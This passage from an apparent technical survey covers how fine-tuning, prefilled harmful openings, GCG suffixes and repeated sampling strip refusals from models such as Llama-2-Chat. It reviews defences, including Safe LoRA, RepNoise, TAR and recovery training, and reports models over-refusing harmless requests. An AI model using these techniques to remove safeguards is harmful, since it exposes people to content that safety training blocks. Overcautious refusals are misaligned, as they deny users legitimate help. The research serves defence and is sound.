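The second explanation was that instruction tuning and safety training have conflicting aims. Instruction data teaches a model to answer every request, which may undo the safety training that taught it to refuse some. The results for MiniGPT-v2, an image-reading model built on Llama-2-Chat 7B, fit this explanation. Zong and colleagues found that it answered 16.5 percent of unsafe questions, up from 3 percent for Llama-2-Chat 7B, and 88.8 percent of safe questions that merely sound dangerous, up from 68.4 percent. The model had become more willing to answer in general, which made it both less safe and less overcautious. However, the results would look the same if the model had simply forgotten how to refuse.

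Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, separated the two explanations more clearly on newer models. They took 100 harmless examples and wrote four versions of each request, which differed in how inclined Llama 3.1 8B was to refuse them. They kept the answers, the number of examples and the amount of training the same. They then measured the harmfulness of the model's answers to AdvBench requests on a five-point scale.

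| Requests the model refused before training | Average harmfulness after training |
|---|---|
| 6 percent | 1.07 |
| 18 percent | 1.62 |
| 49 percent | 1.72 |
| 88 percent | 2.03 |

With the original wording of the same requests, the score was 1.00. Forgetting alone cannot explain the difference, since all the models trained for equally long on the same answers. The difference depended on how often the training contradicted a refusal. Even frequent contradictions affected harmful requests only if the model could not fit the training data by learning a narrow exception for the training prompts. Each version in the table was trained only once, so the order of the two middle rows is less certain than the gap between the first and the last.

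This may help explain the results on Llama-2-Chat, which was known for refusing harmless requests. Ordinary instruction data would have contradicted its safety training more often than a less cautious model's. Wang and colleagues did not test Llama-2-Chat, so this remains a guess.

### Similarity to the safety data

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, proposed that refusals are most fragile when the fine-tuning data resembles the safety-training data. A model that learned to refuse from a narrow range of examples might quickly stop refusing when it trains on similar text with a different purpose.

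Meta never released its safety data, so the researchers could not test this on Llama-2-Chat itself. They built a stand-in by fine-tuning the Llama 2 base model on 52,000 ordinary conversations and up to 7,774 harmful prompts paired with Llama-2-Chat 7B's own responses. They made versions of the stand-in whose safety data was as similar as possible to a planned fine-tuning task, as different as possible, or chosen at random. They measured the similarity of two examples by comparing the model's activations at the last token of each.

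After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the 7B version with 5,000 similar safety examples gave unsafe answers to 44.7 percent of test requests, compared with 39.7 percent for the version with 5,000 dissimilar ones. After fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, the rates were 39 and 35.7 percent. The largest gap on a harmless task without any added defence was about 10 percentage points, for 13B models fine-tuned on dialogue summaries. But the average rates for the two kinds of 13B model already differed by about 6 points before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning may not have caused the whole gap.

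The pattern also had exceptions. With 1,000 safety examples, the 7B version trained on random data gave unsafe answers 56.3 percent of the time after fine-tuning on Alpaca, compared with 48.3 percent for the version trained on similar data. The amount of safety data seems to have mattered at least as much as its similarity, because the 7B version trained on all 7,774 prompts gave unsafe answers 32.3 percent of the time after the same fine-tuning. The stand-in had no reinforcement learning either, so it may have been more fragile than the real Llama-2-Chat 7B.

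These explanations can all be partly right, and researchers have not settled on one. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists similarity alongside several others. One is that a model falls back towards its pretraining because pretraining used so much more data than safety training. Another, discussed in its own section below, is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer.

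### Mixing in safety examples

The simplest defence is to add harmful requests paired with refusals to the fine-tuning data, so that the model is trained to refuse as well as to do the new task. When Qi and colleagues added 250 such examples to Alpaca, the rate of harmful answers on GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 31.8 to 21.8 percent. Adding 1,000 gave 22.1 percent, so more examples did not help. The method worked better against openly harmful data, where mixing 100 safety examples with 100 harmful ones cut the rate from 91.8 to 23 percent. In both cases, the model remained less safe than it had been before fine-tuning.

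Results on Llama 2 depended on the fine-tuning task. On the stand-in with the most safety data, Hsiung and colleagues made safety examples equal to 3 percent of the fine-tuning data. This reduced unsafe answers from 29.7 to 2.7 percent after training on dialogue summaries, but only from 32.3 to 21.7 percent after training on Alpaca. Dialogue summaries look nothing like harmful requests, which may make the two easy for the model to distinguish. Alpaca consists of questions and instructions, as the safety examples do.

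In tests for *AsFT* (2025), mixing in safety examples worked well only within a narrow range of learning rates, and harmfulness rose rapidly outside it. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) uses techniques from continual learning, which aims to teach a model new tasks without making it forget old ones. It applies them to Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B.

### Safe LoRA

Hsu and colleagues designed Safe LoRA to repair a model after fine-tuning, without any safety examples. It relies on Meta's having released both the base model and the chat model. For each layer $i$, the difference between their weights shows what Meta's fine-tuning changed:

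$$V^i=W^i_{\text{chat}}-W^i_{\text{base}},\qquad C^i=\frac{V^i(V^i)^{\top}}{\lVert V^i\rVert_F}$$

A developer's own fine-tuning with LoRA adds an update $\Delta W^i$ to the layer. Multiplying it by $C^i$ gives most weight to the directions in which Meta's training changed the layer most, and little to the others. Safe LoRA does this only in layers where the new update points in a very different direction from the reweighted one:

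$$\Delta W^i\leftarrow C^i\,\Delta W^i\quad\text{if}\quad\frac{\langle\Delta W^i,\;C^i\Delta W^i\rangle_F}{\lVert\Delta W^i\rVert_F\;\lVert C^i\Delta W^i\rVert_F}<\tau$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two updates, with each matrix treated as one long list of numbers. A higher threshold $\tau$ changes more layers, which protects refusals better but removes more of what the model has just learned. Hsu and colleagues call the operation a projection, although $C^i$ only approximates one. They found the approximation about 250 times faster to compute than the exact formula, and usually better at balancing safety and usefulness.

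Safe LoRA reduced the average harmfulness score of Llama-2-Chat 7B fine-tuned on Alpaca from 2.25 to 1.09, close to the original model's 1.06. Mixing safety examples into the training data lowered the score only to 2.04, but the comparison was unfair because Hsu and colleagues seem to have added just ten of them to Alpaca's 50,000 examples.

They also trained the model on 100 harmful examples alone and applied Safe LoRA to every layer. The resulting model matched the original almost exactly in harmfulness, refusals and general quality, which suggests that Safe LoRA had largely undone the training. That is a good outcome when the data is all harmful, but it does not show that the method can separate useful changes from dangerous ones.

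A better test used a mixture of 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples. Safe LoRA changed about 11 percent of the layers and cut the harmfulness score from 2.63 to 1.30. Summary quality, measured by overlap with reference summaries, fell only from 50.7 to 49.8 percent, compared with 34 percent before any fine-tuning. It is surprising that the weight difference $V^i$ works this well as a measure of safety, because it also contains everything else that Meta taught the chat model, such as how to hold a conversation.

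### Representation Noising

Mixing in safety examples and Safe LoRA work only if the person doing the fine-tuning chooses to use them. Rosati and colleagues attempted something harder with Representation Noising (RepNoise), which changes the model before release so that later harmful fine-tuning fails. Training minimises a loss with three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\ell_{\text{stability}}+\alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}}-\beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

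The first term is the ordinary loss on harmless text and preserves the model's abilities. The last is the loss on harmful answers, and the minus sign means training makes those answers less likely. The middle term pushes the model's activations on harmful text towards random noise at every layer. Without this term, the early layers still held the information needed to produce harmful answers, and fine-tuning could quickly recover it. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the terms.

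After fine-tuning on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples, the undefended Llama-2-Chat 7B had harmfulness scores between 0.47 and 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the RepNoise defense, the scores were between 0.08 and 0.13. RepNoise lowered scores on general benchmarks by at most 0.02, and the model could still learn harmless tasks.

The same experiments included a version of Llama-2-Chat 7B with extra safety training on refusals to 10,000 harmful requests. After harmful fine-tuning, it scored between 0.74 and 0.76, no better than the undefended model, so the extra training did not protect against deliberate removal of refusals.

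Rosati and colleagues reported that RepNoise failed at higher learning rates, with more data, and even against harmful questions from a different dataset than the one used to build the defence.

### The retests

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) then showed that RepNoise could fail under almost the same conditions as in the original tests. They used the released model, code and data, and changed only the order of the training examples, which the original code had kept fixed. They ran each attack five times with the examples shuffled. At two of the three learning rates, the worst of the five runs made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended Llama-2-Chat 7B. When they replaced the original training program with a widely used one, the attacks succeeded more consistently.

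A defence for a newer model had the same weakness. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, which removes knowledge about weapons from Llama 3 8B Instruct and trains the model to resist relearning it. The paper describes TAR as the first method to withstand the attacks it considers. After TAR, the model scored about 25 percent on multiple-choice questions related to biological weapons, no better than guessing. Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks five times each, and the best run of each raised the score above 60 percent, close to the level before TAR.

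TAR also damaged the model. The model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 74.4 to 4.8 percent, and it often gave garbled answers to basic questions such as "What is microbiology?" It also complied more often with general harmful requests, with the rate on one test set rising from 4.3 to 18.8 percent. TAR is a form of fine-tuning, and may have weakened the model's earlier safety training as fine-tuning on Alpaca did.

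Qi, Wei and colleagues wrote that such defences may still make attacks harder, but recommended that developers state exactly which attacks a defence should withstand, as makers of safes do. One common rating certifies that a safe resists an expert with ordinary burglary tools for 15 minutes. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, presented in 2026, reports that two simple attacks without any fine-tuning raised success rates against later defences from under 10 percent to between 16 and 97 percent.

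### Llama 3 and later models

Experiments on Llama-2-Chat 7B correctly showed that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, but they were a poor guide to how much it weakens them in other models. GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals weakened more in 2023, and those of some newer open models have weakened much less. When Hsu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on Alpaca with a suitable learning rate, its attack success rate rose by only about 3 percent. A higher learning rate did weaken its refusals, but it also made the model much less useful, so an ordinary developer would have little reason to choose it.

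Llama 3 also needed a larger learning rate than Llama 2 before training on purely harmful examples removed its refusals, even though it initially refused slightly fewer harmful requests than Llama-2-Chat 7B. Here too, the initial refusal rate was a poor guide to robustness.

Wang and colleagues saw even smaller effects in 2026. Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B had average harmfulness scores between 1.00 and 1.13 on AdvBench after training on 1,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca. Part of the difference from Qi and colleagues' 2023 results may come from the data, since Qi and colleagues used about 50 times as many examples.

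The defences for well-meaning developers carried over to Llama 3, but their ranking did not. These are the average harmfulness scores after training on the mixture of dialogue summaries and harmful examples:

| Defence | Llama-2-Chat 7B | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.63 | 1.65 |
| Mixed-in safety examples | 1.32 | 1.24 |
| Safe LoRA | 1.30 | 1.27 |

Safe LoRA was slightly ahead on Llama 2 and slightly behind on Llama 3, where it had to change about 35 percent of the layers, compared with 11 percent on Llama 2. The first row is not a fair comparison of the two models' robustness, because the Llama 3 model went through roughly a tenth as many updates, though at a higher learning rate. *AsFT* extends the use of the weight difference to Qwen 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with a penalty during training instead of a repair afterwards.

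RepNoise had already failed on Llama-2-Chat 7B once the order of the training data changed, so the choice of model was not the main problem for defences against attackers. It is also unclear how any of these defences would behave on much larger models. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* points out that the cost of an attack depends on the price of each training step and the number of steps needed. Its author knew of no rigorous study of how that number changes with model size.

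## Safety training that changes mainly the first few words

Adversarial suffixes, harmful fine-tuning and even harmless fine-tuning can all weaken the refusals of Llama-2-Chat 7B. In June 2024, Qi and colleagues proposed a common cause, shallow safety alignment, in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argued that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer. It makes the model very likely to open with a refusal, which the model then completes using language patterns the base model had already learned. If an attack gets the answer past its first few words without a refusal, little else prevents a harmful answer. A deeply aligned model could return to refusing even after a harmful start.

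### Comparing the chat model with its base model

To test this idea, researchers need the weights of both the chat model and its base model, and Meta had published both. They give the two models the same text and compare the probabilities each assigns to every possible next token.

The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a request $x$ and the first $t-1$ tokens of an answer, $y_{<t}$, the divergence of the chat model from the base model at position $t$ is

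$$D_t=\sum_{v}\pi_{\text{chat}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where the sum runs over all 32,000 tokens $v$ in the vocabulary. It is zero if the two models give identical probabilities and grows as they move apart. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the first token can only be a refusing word or something else. The base model gives the refusing word a probability of 0.10 and the chat model 0.99. The divergence is then

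$$0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.10}+0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.90}\approx 2.22\ \text{nats}$$

If the two models assign probabilities of 0.50 and 0.55 to a later word, the same calculation gives about 0.005 nats, more than 400 times smaller. A shallowly aligned model would show a large divergence at the start of the answer and very little afterwards.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had compared the two Llama models in this way six months earlier, though not specifically on harmful requests. They had Llama-2-Chat 7B answer 1,000 varied instructions, always picking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same text so far and checked how highly it ranked the token the chat model had picked. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7 percent of positions and among its top three at 92.2 percent.

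The models disagreed mostly on tokens that conveyed style or caution, such as "However", "sorry" and "cannot". They usually agreed on words that carried factual content, and they diverged less as the answer went on. Lin and colleagues concluded that chat training in general mostly teaches a style. They showed that a base model could come close to a chat model, and sometimes surpass it, with only a system prompt and three example answers.

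Qi and colleagues paired each of the 330 harmful requests from the 2023 fine-tuning study with a harmful answer, written by a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that they had modified to stop refusing. For both Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 7B, the divergence on these answers was far higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

Lin and colleagues compared the base and chat models on answers the chat model had written, so agreement at later positions shows only that the base model can finish what the chat model began. If the two models agree at later positions in a harmful answer, safety training has done little to make further harmful words less likely after the first ones.

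### Refusing openings

Llama-2-Chat 7B's refusals were very uniform. It began 96.1 percent of its answers to the 330 requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Gemma 7B's chat version began 96.7 percent of its answers with "I am unable".

Qi and colleagues tested how much of a model's safety could come from a refusing opening alone. They took base models, which had no safety training, and used prefilling: they fixed the first words of each answer as a refusal and let the model continue from there. They then measured how often the completed answers were harmful, using GPT-4 as the judge, as in the 2023 study.

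| Opening given to the base model | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 percent | 85.4 percent |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 percent | 14.1 percent |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 percent | 3.9 percent |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 percent | 1.0 percent |

Starting the answer with the five words "I apologize, but I cannot" brought both base models' rates of harmful answers close to those of their chat versions, which were 0 percent for Llama 2 7B and 2.1 percent for Gemma 7B with no fixed opening. The base models had learned from ordinary writing that a text with this opening seldom goes on to give instructions. Safety training can therefore achieve a very low rate of harmful answers by making a few opening words more likely. The table shows that this shortcut exists, but not that Meta's training used it. The evidence that it did is the divergence along the harmful answers and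 what happens when someone replaces the refusing opening.

### Harmful openings and repeated sampling

Qi and colleagues next reversed the experiment and gave the chat models the opening tokens of a harmful answer. The models almost never produced harmful content without such an opening, but the rate quickly rose to over 50 percent as the number of tokens increased. For Llama-2-Chat 7B, it was 42.1 percent after 5 tokens, 51.5 percent after 10 and 57.0 percent after 40. Most of the rise came in the first five tokens, as one would expect if the safety training mainly affects the start of an answer.

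The same finding explains why GCG can aim for an affirmative opening instead of a complete harmful answer. The suffix only has to change the first few words of the response, and the model usually supplies the rest.

A model can also, by chance, fail to begin with a refusal. Programs that run language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, and settings such as the temperature control how often they pick less likely tokens. *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) showed that changing these settings and sampling repeatedly could get harmful answers from open models without altering the request or the weights.

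Qi and colleagues repeated this experiment on Llama-2-Chat 7B. They sampled one answer at each of many settings and kept the most harmful one. The attack succeeded on 54.9 percent of their own test requests and on 84.3 percent of the requests that Huang and colleagues had used. These rates count a request as answered if any attempt worked, so they are not comparable with rates for a single answer. They do show that a highly probable opening gives little protection against repeated sampling. If a model begins with a refusing word 99 percent of the time, 50 independent attempts have about a 39 percent chance of producing at least one answer that begins differently.

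Both experiments left out Meta's default system prompt. Leaving it out generally made prefilling more successful, so the rates may be lower for a model that runs with the prompt.

### What fine-tuning changes first

If refusals depend on a few opening tokens, fine-tuning should be able to remove them quickly. Qi and colleagues repeated the 2023 experiment with 100 harmful examples on Llama-2-Chat 7B, this time measuring the loss, the gradient and the change in probabilities separately at each token position in the answer.

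At the start of training, the loss and gradients were largest at the first few tokens, where the chat model assigned a very low probability to a compliant opening. The attack success rate rose from 1.5 percent to 22.4 percent after two updates, 76.4 percent after four and 87.9 percent after six. By then the model's probabilities had changed most at the first tokens and much less at later ones.

Harmless data gave a similar pattern, which suggests another reason why ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals. Llama-2-Chat 7B had learned to begin ordinary answers with stock phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" Responses in task-specific datasets often start directly with the answer, such as a summary or a database query. The model gives these openings a low probability, so training produces large gradients at the first tokens, which may also disturb the openings it uses to refuse.

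The timing fits this explanation. With fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, the attack success rate reached 22.1 percent after ten updates and 25.5 percent after more than 600. With database queries, it was 13.6 percent after ten updates and 14.9 percent at the end. Qi and colleagues presented the explanation as a hypothesis. The measurements do not rule out others, because early fine-tuning updates tend to be large for many reasons.

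### Why ordinary training does not teach recovery

Let $h$ be a harmful answer to the request $x$, with first token $h_1$. The probability that a model writes the whole answer is

$$p(h\mid x)=p(h_1\mid x)\times p(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

Training can make this product arbitrarily small by reducing only the first factor. In the extreme case, the model never writes $h_1$ but would continue with certainty if someone else wrote it. A safety test that consists only of sending requests and reading the answers cannot distinguish this model from one that would stop after $h_1$.

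Neither stage of Meta's safety training did much to make the model less likely to continue a harmful answer once it had started one. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned from answers written by people, and people don't write examples that start to explain a crime and then refuse partway through. In RLHF, the reward models scored answers the chat model itself had produced. Once the chat model began nearly every answer to a harmful request with a refusal, it hardly ever produced a harmful start, so the reward almost never depended on what came after one.

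Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) added a mathematical explanation for this effect in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. After the words "I cannot fulfill", a base model can already predict much of the remaining refusal, so the later tokens give little training signal, and training on a complete refusal mostly changes how the response begins. They proved that if the base model gives each later token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, the later positions contribute at most order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ to the gradient. The result covers supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers without a reward model.

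Real models meet the theorem's condition only loosely. When Lyu and colleagues measured Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5, where the training signal is weaker than at the start of the answer but far from zero. The missing examples probably matter more, because even a strong signal at the end of a refusal would teach the model only how to continue refusing, not what to do in the middle of a harmful answer.

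### Training on recovery examples

The first remedy that Qi and colleagues tried was to supply the missing examples. Each one consists of a harmful request $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, and then a refusal $r$. The text switches abruptly from one to the other, which makes it incoherent as writing but useful for training. They fine-tuned Llama-2-Chat 7B with the objective

$$\min_\theta\ \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y'\mid x')\big]$$

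Half the time $k$ was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The second term used harmless instructions $x'$ with the original model's answers $y'$, to keep the model's other behaviour unchanged. The safety set had only 256 requests.

| Attack | Llama-2-Chat 7B | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1 percent | 2.8 percent |
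| First 40 tokens of a harmful answer | 57.0 percent | 4.5 percent |
| GCG, the 330 requests | 36.5 percent | 18.4 percent |
| GCG, AdvBench | 65.6 percent | 19.0 percent |
| Repeated sampling, the 330 requests | 54.9 percent | 11.3 percent |
| Repeated sampling, Huang and colleagues' requests | 84.3 percent | 1.0 percent |

The training also greatly increased the divergence from the base model at later tokens of harmful answers, so it had the intended effect on depth. It helped least against GCG, which searched for a new suffix on the retrained model. The GCG figures average the best three of ten searches on each model, because many searches failed.

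The improvement came from the recovery examples, not just from the additional safety training. Lyu and colleagues later tested this by fine-tuning Llama-2-Chat 7B on the same safety data in different ways. After more training on ordinary refusals, harmful openings of 25 to 100 tokens still worked 75 to 84 percent of the time. With recovery examples, the rate fell to between 4 and 21 percent.

The same experiments showed a limit of training the model to recover only at the start of an answer. If a harmful passage appeared later, even after the model had begun to refuse, the model could continue from it, and such attacks still succeeded 18 to 34 percent of the time. When Lyu and colleagues varied the position of the harmful passages during training, the rates fell to between 3 and 6 percent. The model had apparently learned to recover mainly in situations like those it was trained on.

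The drawbacks of recovery training are less certain. Qi and colleagues found that the retrained model's answers were better than an older OpenAI model's 49.5 percent of the time, compared with 51.8 percent for the original model's. That comparison measures general quality and would miss most refusals of harmless requests. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found in *Any-Depth Alignment* that the recovery-trained Llama 2 refused more harmless requests than before.

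Recovery training gave only partial protection against further fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate was 55.2 percent for the recovery-trained model and 88.9 percent for the original. Recovery training protected better against fine-tuning on harmless data. After fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, the rates were 2.1 and 23.4 percent, respectively.

### Protecting the first tokens during fine-tuning

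The second remedy applies during someone else's fine-tuning. If most of the damage occurs at the first few tokens, the training program can hold the model's probabilities there close to their original values and leave the rest of the answer free to change. Qi and colleagues replaced the usual loss at each position $t$ with

$$\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\big(1+e^{\beta_t\Delta_t}\big),\qquad \Delta_t=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{original}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

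The gradient of this loss is the ordinary gradient multiplied by $2\sigma(\beta_t\Delta_t)$, where $\sigma$ is the squeezing function from the reward model's loss. At the start of training, $\Delta_t=0$ and the factor is 1. As training makes the token $y_t$ more likely than it originally was, $\Delta_t$ becomes negative and the factor shrinks.

The constant $\beta_t$ sets how quickly the gradient shrinks as a token becomes more likely. If a token has become ten times as likely as before, a $\beta_t$ of 2 reduces the gradient to about 2 percent of its ordinary size, while a $\beta_t$ of 0.1 reduces it to 89 percent. Qi and colleagues used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for all later ones.

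They also increased the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates, a common practice called warm-up. Warm-up is necessary because the penalty has no effect at the start, when the factor is still 1, and a few large updates at that point could remove the refusals. The table shows the attack success rates after fine-tuning Llama-2-Chat 7B. Before fine-tuning, they were 1.5 percent or lower.

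| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss with warm-up | Early-token penalty with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 percent | 89.4 percent | 4.6 percent |
| 100 examples of total obedience | 79.5 percent | 44.8 percent | 8.1 percent |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 percent | 3.8 percent | 3.2 percent |
| Database queries | 15.4 percent | 3.3 percent | 3.2 percent |

The penalty made a very large difference against harmful data. On the two harmless tasks, warm-up alone achieved nearly all of the improvement. This agrees with the finding that ordinary fine-tuning does most of its damage in the first ten updates. A developer with harmless data could therefore avoid most of the problem without a new loss function.

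The position of the penalty also mattered. A weak penalty applied equally at every token left the attack success rate at 86.2 percent after harmful fine-tuning. A strong penalty at every token kept the model safe but prevented it from learning. It scored 2.1 percent on school mathematics, compared with 41.7 percent after ordinary training and 37.4 percent with the penalty concentrated on the first five tokens.

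This is good evidence that much of the effect of safety training in Llama-2-Chat 7B depends on the first few tokens of a response. Like Safe LoRA, the defence works only if whoever runs the fine-tuning chooses to use it.

### Longer openings and newer models

Zhang and colleagues extended the prefilling test to much longer openings and to newer models, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and gpt-oss. They fine-tuned a model to write long harmful answers and used the first part of each answer as the opening. On AdvBench, a 25-token opening reduced refusal rates from nearly 100 percent to below 10 percent. Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model whose API allowed prefilling, was more resistant, but its refusal rate fell below 25 percent with a 100-token opening.

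Recovery training also helped with these longer openings, but further fine-tuning weakened its effect. With openings of 500 tokens, a recovery-trained Gemma 2 9B refused between 47 and 61 percent of the time, depending on the test set, while the ordinary version almost never refused. Fifty updates on Alpaca then cut the recovery-trained model's refusal rate after 100-token openings from 90 to 10 percent. For Llama-2-Chat 7B, Qi and colleagues found that recovery training made refusals more durable under harmless fine-tuning, but they tested this with plain requests. Models seem to lose the ability to recover from a harmful start more easily than the ability to refuse at the beginning.

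The test detected refusals by matching stock phrases in the next 50 tokens, so the rates may overstate how much harmful content the models went on to write. The drop is too large for that method alone to explain.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the models still carried information about harm while they continued a harmful answer. In a chat model's input, a short marker shows where the assistant's turn begins. When they inserted this marker again in the middle of a harmful answer, the models often started to refuse. Without any retraining, Gemma 2 9B refused between 79 and 94 percent of the time when the marker came after the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer.

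A simple classifier reading the model's activations at the inserted marker could separate harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5 percent accuracy. The separation was much less clear at the last ordinary token of the answer. Safety training seems to have tied refusal to the start of a turn, which fits the shallow pattern well. But the finding also shows that "shallow" describes the model's behaviour, not everything its activations represent.

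The weakness first observed in Llama-2-Chat 7B and Gemma 7B has persisted across developers and model generations. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) reports that even the latest open-weight models remained susceptible to prefilled openings, and that larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

### Models that reason before answering

In principle, a reasoning model can use its chain of thought to notice a harmful request and correct a bad start before it answers. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested whether four open models do this: Qwen3 8B, Olmo 3 7B Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b.

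A simple classifier used a reasoning model's activations at the first token of its reasoning to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal, with up to 88 percent accuracy, averaged over refusals and compliant answers. The first word of the reasoning was almost useless for the same prediction. In Llama-2-Chat 7B, the opening words largely determined whether the model refused, while in the reasoning models the activations could be used to predict the outcome before any revealing word appeared.

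To test whether later reasoning changed the outcome, Ri and colleagues cut the chain of thought short at various points and sampled eight final answers from each. They measured how uncertain the outcome still was with $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of refusals. This ranges from 0 (always the same outcome) to 1 (an even split). After the first 20 percent of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2, roughly the value for a 95 to 5 split. Turning the reasoning on or off changed the majority outcome for at most 30 percent of requests, and no model gave both fewer harmful answers and fewer false refusals as a result.

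An early prediction is not a fault in itself, since many requests are plainly harmful or harmless and need no deliberation. Experiments that change the start of the reasoning provide stronger evidence. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, gave several models the first 200 words of reasoning from a small, unsafe model. A 32-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family then gave safe answers to 35 percent of harmful requests, down from 72 percent. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama version of R1 was given safe reasoning from the 32-billion-parameter model, its rate of safe answers rose from 58 to 71 percent. The models tended to follow the reasoning they were given, whether it was safe or unsafe.

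A different failure can occur at the end of the reasoning. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a classifier to estimate from a model's activations how likely it was to refuse. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the estimate stayed high through most of the reasoning and dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models such as Phi-4-Reasoning showed little or no drop. When the researchers switched off about 3 percent of the attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, attacks on the poorly aligned models succeeded less than 10 percent of the time.

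The classifier could have learned to recognise harmful requests rather than to predict refusals, because Yin and colleagues trained it on refused requests from AdvBench and answered requests from an ordinary chat collection. If so, its high estimates mean that the models detected the harm throughout but did not act on it. Under either interpretation, the critical position was the start of the final answer, long after the model's first token. "The first few words" therefore describes Llama-2-Chat well but is too narrow for reasoning models, which can fail at the start of either the reasoning or the answer.

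### Whether safety training has to be shallow

All this shows that current safety training is often shallow. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) goes further and argues that this shallowness is inherent in models that predict one token at a time, whether developers use supervised fine-tuning, RLHF or DPO. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights behind them receive training signals from many parts of the loss. A late token contributes only to its own part, so it produces a weaker update.

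The recovery training results count against the stronger claim. Qi and colleagues used the ordinary next-token loss and changed only the examples, and the effect reached much further into the answer. The weaker signal at later tokens may well be a real tendency, but it depends on what the training text contains. When a refusal follows a harmful passage, its first words are improbable, so they produce a strong signal wherever they occur.

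Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, obtained a deeper effect without recovery examples. They took versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Yi 1.5 9B whose refusals others had removed, and retrained them with DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe answers. One version of the training presented the pairs in random order. The other presented them from easy to hard in three stages, and each stage measured change from the model produced by the previous one. A pair was easy if the model's answer before retraining already resembled the safe one.

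To measure depth, Kumar and colleagues took unsafe answers and calculated how far training had reduced the log-probability of each token:

$$\delta(t)=\log\pi_{\text{before}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{after}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average was 3.3 with random order and 9.0 with the staged method. Prefilling also became less effective:

| Model | Before retraining | DPO in random order | Staged DPO |
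|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 88.2 percent | 41.6 percent | 29.1 percent |
| Qwen3 8B | 88.8 percent | 60.0 percent | 23.5 percent |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 82.0 percent | 34.2 percent | 15.3 percent |

Even the random-order version was not very shallow by this measure, since a reduction of 3.3 makes a token about 27 times less likely. One probable reason is that DPO trains on the unsafe answers themselves and directly lowers the probability of their later tokens, while RLHF on a model's own refusals does not. However, a lower probability for an exact harmful word does not rule out a harmful answer, because the model can use another harmful word instead. The staged method also reduced probabilities at nearly every position, including the first, so part of its advantage may come from stronger training overall. The prefilling results are better evidence of recovery, and they show a clear but incomplete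 improvement.

Reinforcement learning can also teach recovery if the training includes bad starts. Peng and colleagues gave reasoning models an unsafe beginning to their reasoning on some harmful requests and an overcautious one on some harmless requests. The reward depended only on the final answer, so a model had to abandon the given reasoning to score well. Compared with the same reinforcement learning without these beginnings, this improved safety scores by an average of 12.3 percent on direct harmful requests and 21 percent on jailbreak prompts, and it also reduced false refusals. The gains appeared even without prefilled reasoning at test time. The method closes a gap that Qi and colleagues had identified in ordinary RLHF, where the model almost never generates a bad start itself.

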